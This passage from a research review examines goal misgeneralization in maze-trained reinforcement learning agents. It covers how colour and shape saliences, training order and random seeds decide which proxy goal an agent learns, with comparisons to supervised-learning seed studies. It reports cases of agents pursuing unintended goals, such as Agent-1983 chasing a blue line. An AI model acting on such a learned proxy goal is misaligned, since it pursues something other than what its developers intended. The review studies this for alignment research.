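1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest, leaving out near-ties, and got 89.73% accuracy. They discuss this figure alongside the 108 agents trained without distractors, but their appendix describes it as an average over the full set. The figure measures how consistent an agent's choices are with each other, so an agent with very unusual preferences could score as well as a typical one.

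Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. The cross was the most salient feature, and black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, was the least salient. Agents trained on black objects mostly looked for the right shape.

Goals from early training also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, unlike one trained only on the red cross. The same pattern appeared across the agents trained in two stages.

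When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more after the second stage, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change an agent's final preferences substantially. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

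### How training raises an object's value

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. It describes an agent with ten numbers, w, instead of the 4.8 million weights in its network. An object is a list of features, φ, with a 1 for each colour or shape it has and a 0 for each one it lacks. Its value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw.

The matrix S contains the saliences. Its diagonal entries affect how quickly the agent comes to value each feature, and its off-diagonal entries allow training on one feature to change the value of another. When an agent chooses between two objects, each object has a weight of e^v and reaching neither has a weight of 1. The probability of each outcome is proportional to its weight.

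Training on a goal raises the goal's value until it reaches 1/τ, where τ controls how random the agent's choices remain. If training continues to that point without a distractor, the numbers change from w₀ to

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The part in square brackets determines how far w moves, and Sᵀφ determines the direction. Other objects gain value too, depending on how similar they are to the goal. The matrix S also determines this similarity, so two objects that look alike to a person may not be similar in the model.

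Suppose there are only two features, w₀ is zero, and S has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The training goal has both features, so φ = (1, 1), Sᵀφ = (2, 1) and ‖Sᵀφ‖² = 5. The formula gives w = (0.4/τ, 0.2/τ). An object with only the first feature has a value of 2 × 0.4/τ = 0.8/τ, and one with only the second has a value of 0.2/τ. At τ = 0.2, these values are 4 and 1. When choosing between these objects, the agent picks the one with the first feature about 95% of the time, even though both features were present in every training level.

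If both saliences are 1, the two objects have the same value and the agent has no preference. Small differences between seeds could then decide. Brown and Young use the same S for every agent, so their model has no place for such differences, but we can see what would happen if a seed changed one salience by 0.1:

| Saliences | Value with only the first feature | Value with only the second feature | First chosen, at τ = 0.2 |
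|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.80/τ | 0.20/τ | 95% |
| 2 and 1.1 | 0.77/τ | 0.23/τ | 94% |
| 1 and 1 | 0.50/τ | 0.50/τ | 50% |
| 1.1 and 1 | 0.55/τ | 0.45/τ | 62% |

The same change has little effect when one feature is far more salient, but it moves an evenly balanced agent's preference from 50% to 62%. In this toy case, nearly every seed would learn the same preference under the unequal recipe, while seeds would differ under the equal one. The preference also depends on τ. At 0.698, the value Brown and Young fitted to their agents, saliences of 2 and 1 produce a preference of only about 70%.

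The formula also reproduces the effects of training order. Suppose red, diamond and cross all have a salience of 1, and the agent trains first on a red diamond and then on a red cross. The first stage raises the values of red and diamond by 0.5/τ each. The red cross is then already worth 0.5/τ, so the second stage adds only another 0.5/τ, split equally between red and cross. The agent ends up valuing red at 0.75/τ, diamond at 0.5/τ and cross at 0.25/τ. If it had trained only on the red cross, it would value cross at 0.5/τ.

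Brown and Young compare this to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, in which an animal learns little about a new signal if an old one already predicts the reward. Something similar might happen within a single stage of training. If the seed leads a network to rely on colour first, the network may earn most of the reward before it learns much about shape. However, Brown and Young deliberately changed the order of goals and did not test whether chance has this effect.

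### How much the training sequence predicts

The model has 57 fitted numbers: 55 entries in S, τ, and one starting value for all of w. Brown and Young compared it with simpler and more detailed alternatives. They measured error by the KL divergence between the predicted and observed choices, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Prediction based on | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 |
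| The last goal only | 0.204 |
| The whole sequence, ignoring order | 0.153 |
| The whole sequence in order | 0.151 |
| Each agent's own value for every feature | 0.125 |
| Each agent's own value for every object | 0.092 |

Using only the last goal produces a large error, which confirms that earlier training matters. Ignoring the order of the goals adds very little error, so order effects are real but explain only a small part of the overall variation.

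The table also gives a rough idea of how much the seed could matter. Fitting a separate value for every object and agent reduces the error by 0.276 compared with assuming equal chances, and the sequence model achieves about 79% of that reduction. The other 21% includes any seed effects, but also any flaws in the model and the effect of objects whose value is not simply the sum of their colour and shape.

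The sequence model correctly predicts the more frequent choice for 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% when Brown and Young exclude episodes in which the agent reached neither object. These figures measure how well a training sequence predicts preferences without using the agent's other choices, which the 89.73% figure relies on.

Brown and Young trained each sequence with only one seed, so these results don't measure how seeds split between proxies. The agents also aren't fully independent. The 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors are copies of 12 first-stage agents, so a chance outcome in one first stage could affect eight later agents. The finding that crosses are the most salient shape comes from three single-stage agents, one for each colour. An average error can also hide a few sequences for which the seed matters a great deal.

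Agent-1983, from Ramanauskas and Şimşek's study, was trained on a red line against black, but it competently pursued a blue line when the alternative was a green one. It even slightly preferred the blue line to a red gem. Brown and Young found that training on one feature can raise or lower the value of another, which they call *feature confusion*. But Agent-1983 was an outlier among agents trained with the same recipe, so the recipe alone doesn't explain its attraction to blue.

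### Shape in one maze, colour in another

Brown and Young's result seems to conflict with the maze experiment of Langosco and colleagues, whose agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line after training on a yellow line. The recipes differ in many ways:

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training goal | Yellow line | Yellow, red or white line | 12 coloured shapes |
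| Maze width in squares | 3 to 25 | 5 | 8 |
| Image width in pixels | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| Width of one square in pixels | 2–3 in the largest mazes | About 13 | 16 |
| Training steps | 200 million | 10 million | 3 million per stage |
| Seeds per recipe | Several | 100 or 512 | 1 |

Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to convolutional networks, which detect local patterns, and cite earlier studies that found the same bias. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, so this can't be the whole explanation. The two networks do differ, since Brown and Young's has three convolutional layers and the other is a deeper residual network, in which shortcuts carry information past some of the layers.

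Small images could have made colour more useful in the original maze, since the shape of a line two or three pixels wide is hard to make out. But most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents also chose the yellow gem over the red line when the maze squares were about 13 pixels wide. Their colour-channel finding explains much of that preference. When they trained agents on a red line against black instead, the agents showed no overall preference for colour or shape.

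The result also depends on which shape and colour are competing. In Brown and Young's fitted matrix, the feature strengths are 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for both ring and plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black, so the diamond is weaker than red or blue. In line with these strengths, the agent trained on a red cross had a stronger preference for crosses than for red. The agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Langosco and colleagues tested a single pair of shapes, and the line might be one of the weaker shapes.

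With these fitted values, the formula predicts that an agent trained on a red cross will choose a blue cross over a red ring about 87% of the time when it reaches either. It predicts that an agent trained on a red diamond will choose a blue diamond over the red ring only about 57% of the time, which is close enough to a tie that the seed might matter. The actual agent trained on the red diamond strongly preferred red, so the formula might be wrong about diamonds, or this seed might have happened to favour colour. Repeating the red-diamond recipe with, say, 50 seeds would help to tell which.

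### When seeds split in supervised learning

In supervised learning, a network learns from labelled examples instead of rewards. D'Amour and colleagues found in stress tests that the seed can affect such a network's behaviour even when ordinary test scores match. Supervised experiments are easier to control because the network's behaviour does not change which examples it sees.

Seeds may share a preference for colour because a network receives colour directly but must learn to recognise shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek raise this argument, citing Scimeca and colleagues' 2021 image-recognition study of which shortcut cues networks choose. But their own results split evenly after training on a red line, which suggests that colour's advantage is not always decisive.

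The recipe can change such a preference considerably. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained networks to judge whether two objects in a picture were identical. The training objects either matched in colour, texture and shape or differed in all three. A *vision transformer*, a network that can compare distant parts of an image directly, learned mainly to compare colours when trained from random weights. Of the pairs that matched only in colour, it labelled 86% "same". The figure was 12% for a transformer first trained to match photographs with captions, a method called CLIP. Both figures are medians over five seeds.

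However, a median can hide a minority of seeds that behave differently. Tartaglini and colleagues found two such cases in networks pretrained using captions. When they fine-tuned the transformer on outline squiggles, most seeds were nearly perfect on other kinds of object, but one of the five did substantially worse. When they fine-tuned a convolutional network on handwritten characters, two of five seeds formed a lower-scoring group. Within each setup, the networks started from the same pretrained weights, so the split came from randomness in fine-tuning, which can include the order of the examples and the starting weights of a newly added final layer.

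These two setups had the best overall results on new kinds of object, and no other setup showed a clear split. With only five seeds per setup, the exact 95% interval for the share of poor seeds is about 1% to 72% for the transformer and 5% to 85% for the convolutional network. The poor seeds also made more errors on the task itself, which is closer to a capability failure than to learning a proxy goal.

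### Initial weights or data order

A single seed usually sets both the initial weights and the order of the training data. To separate their effects, researchers use two seeds and change one at a time. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports an experiment that combined each of several weight initializations with each of several data orders. Initial weights and data order caused about the same amount of variation in validation scores. However, only the final layer started from random weights, because the rest of the network had already been trained.

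*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) provides the closest comparison to goal misgeneralization, because it measures out-of-distribution accuracy. The study used five seeds for the weights and three for the data order, and compared three of each. The weight seed and the data-order seed affected out-of-distribution accuracy to a similar extent, without affecting accuracy on familiar data. Changing just one of them sometimes changed out-of-distribution accuracy by more than 90%.

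Data order may matter slightly more than the initial weights in some settings. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), changing the order seemed to cause somewhat more variation. But that study measured how much different parts of the training data contributed to learning, which might not predict how a model behaves.

These factors can also interact, so asking which matters more may be too simple. *The FID Lottery* (2026) describes image generators whose quality scores varied between training runs. Changing only the initial weights produced about 67% of the usual spread in scores, and changing only the random noise used in training produced about 77%. The same initial weights could rank among the best with one draw of data and noise and among the worst with another. If goals in reinforcement learning depend on such combinations, there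 may be no initial weights that reliably lead to the intended goal.

None of the reinforcement learning experiments described so far separates these causes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the initial weights and the training levels together. Separating the causes is harder than in supervised learning. Even if two agents play the same levels in the same order, different initial weights lead them to take different actions, so they learn from different experience. Agents also sample their actions randomly, which adds more variation.

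An experiment could train one agent on each combination of ten sets of initial weights and ten random draws of levels and actions. Agents train quickly enough in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze to make those 100 runs practical. If agents with the same initial weights usually chose the same object, the weights would be the main cause. If agents with the same draw of levels and actions agreed instead, the cause would be their training experience. If neither group agreed, the goal would depend on the particular combination of weights and training experience.
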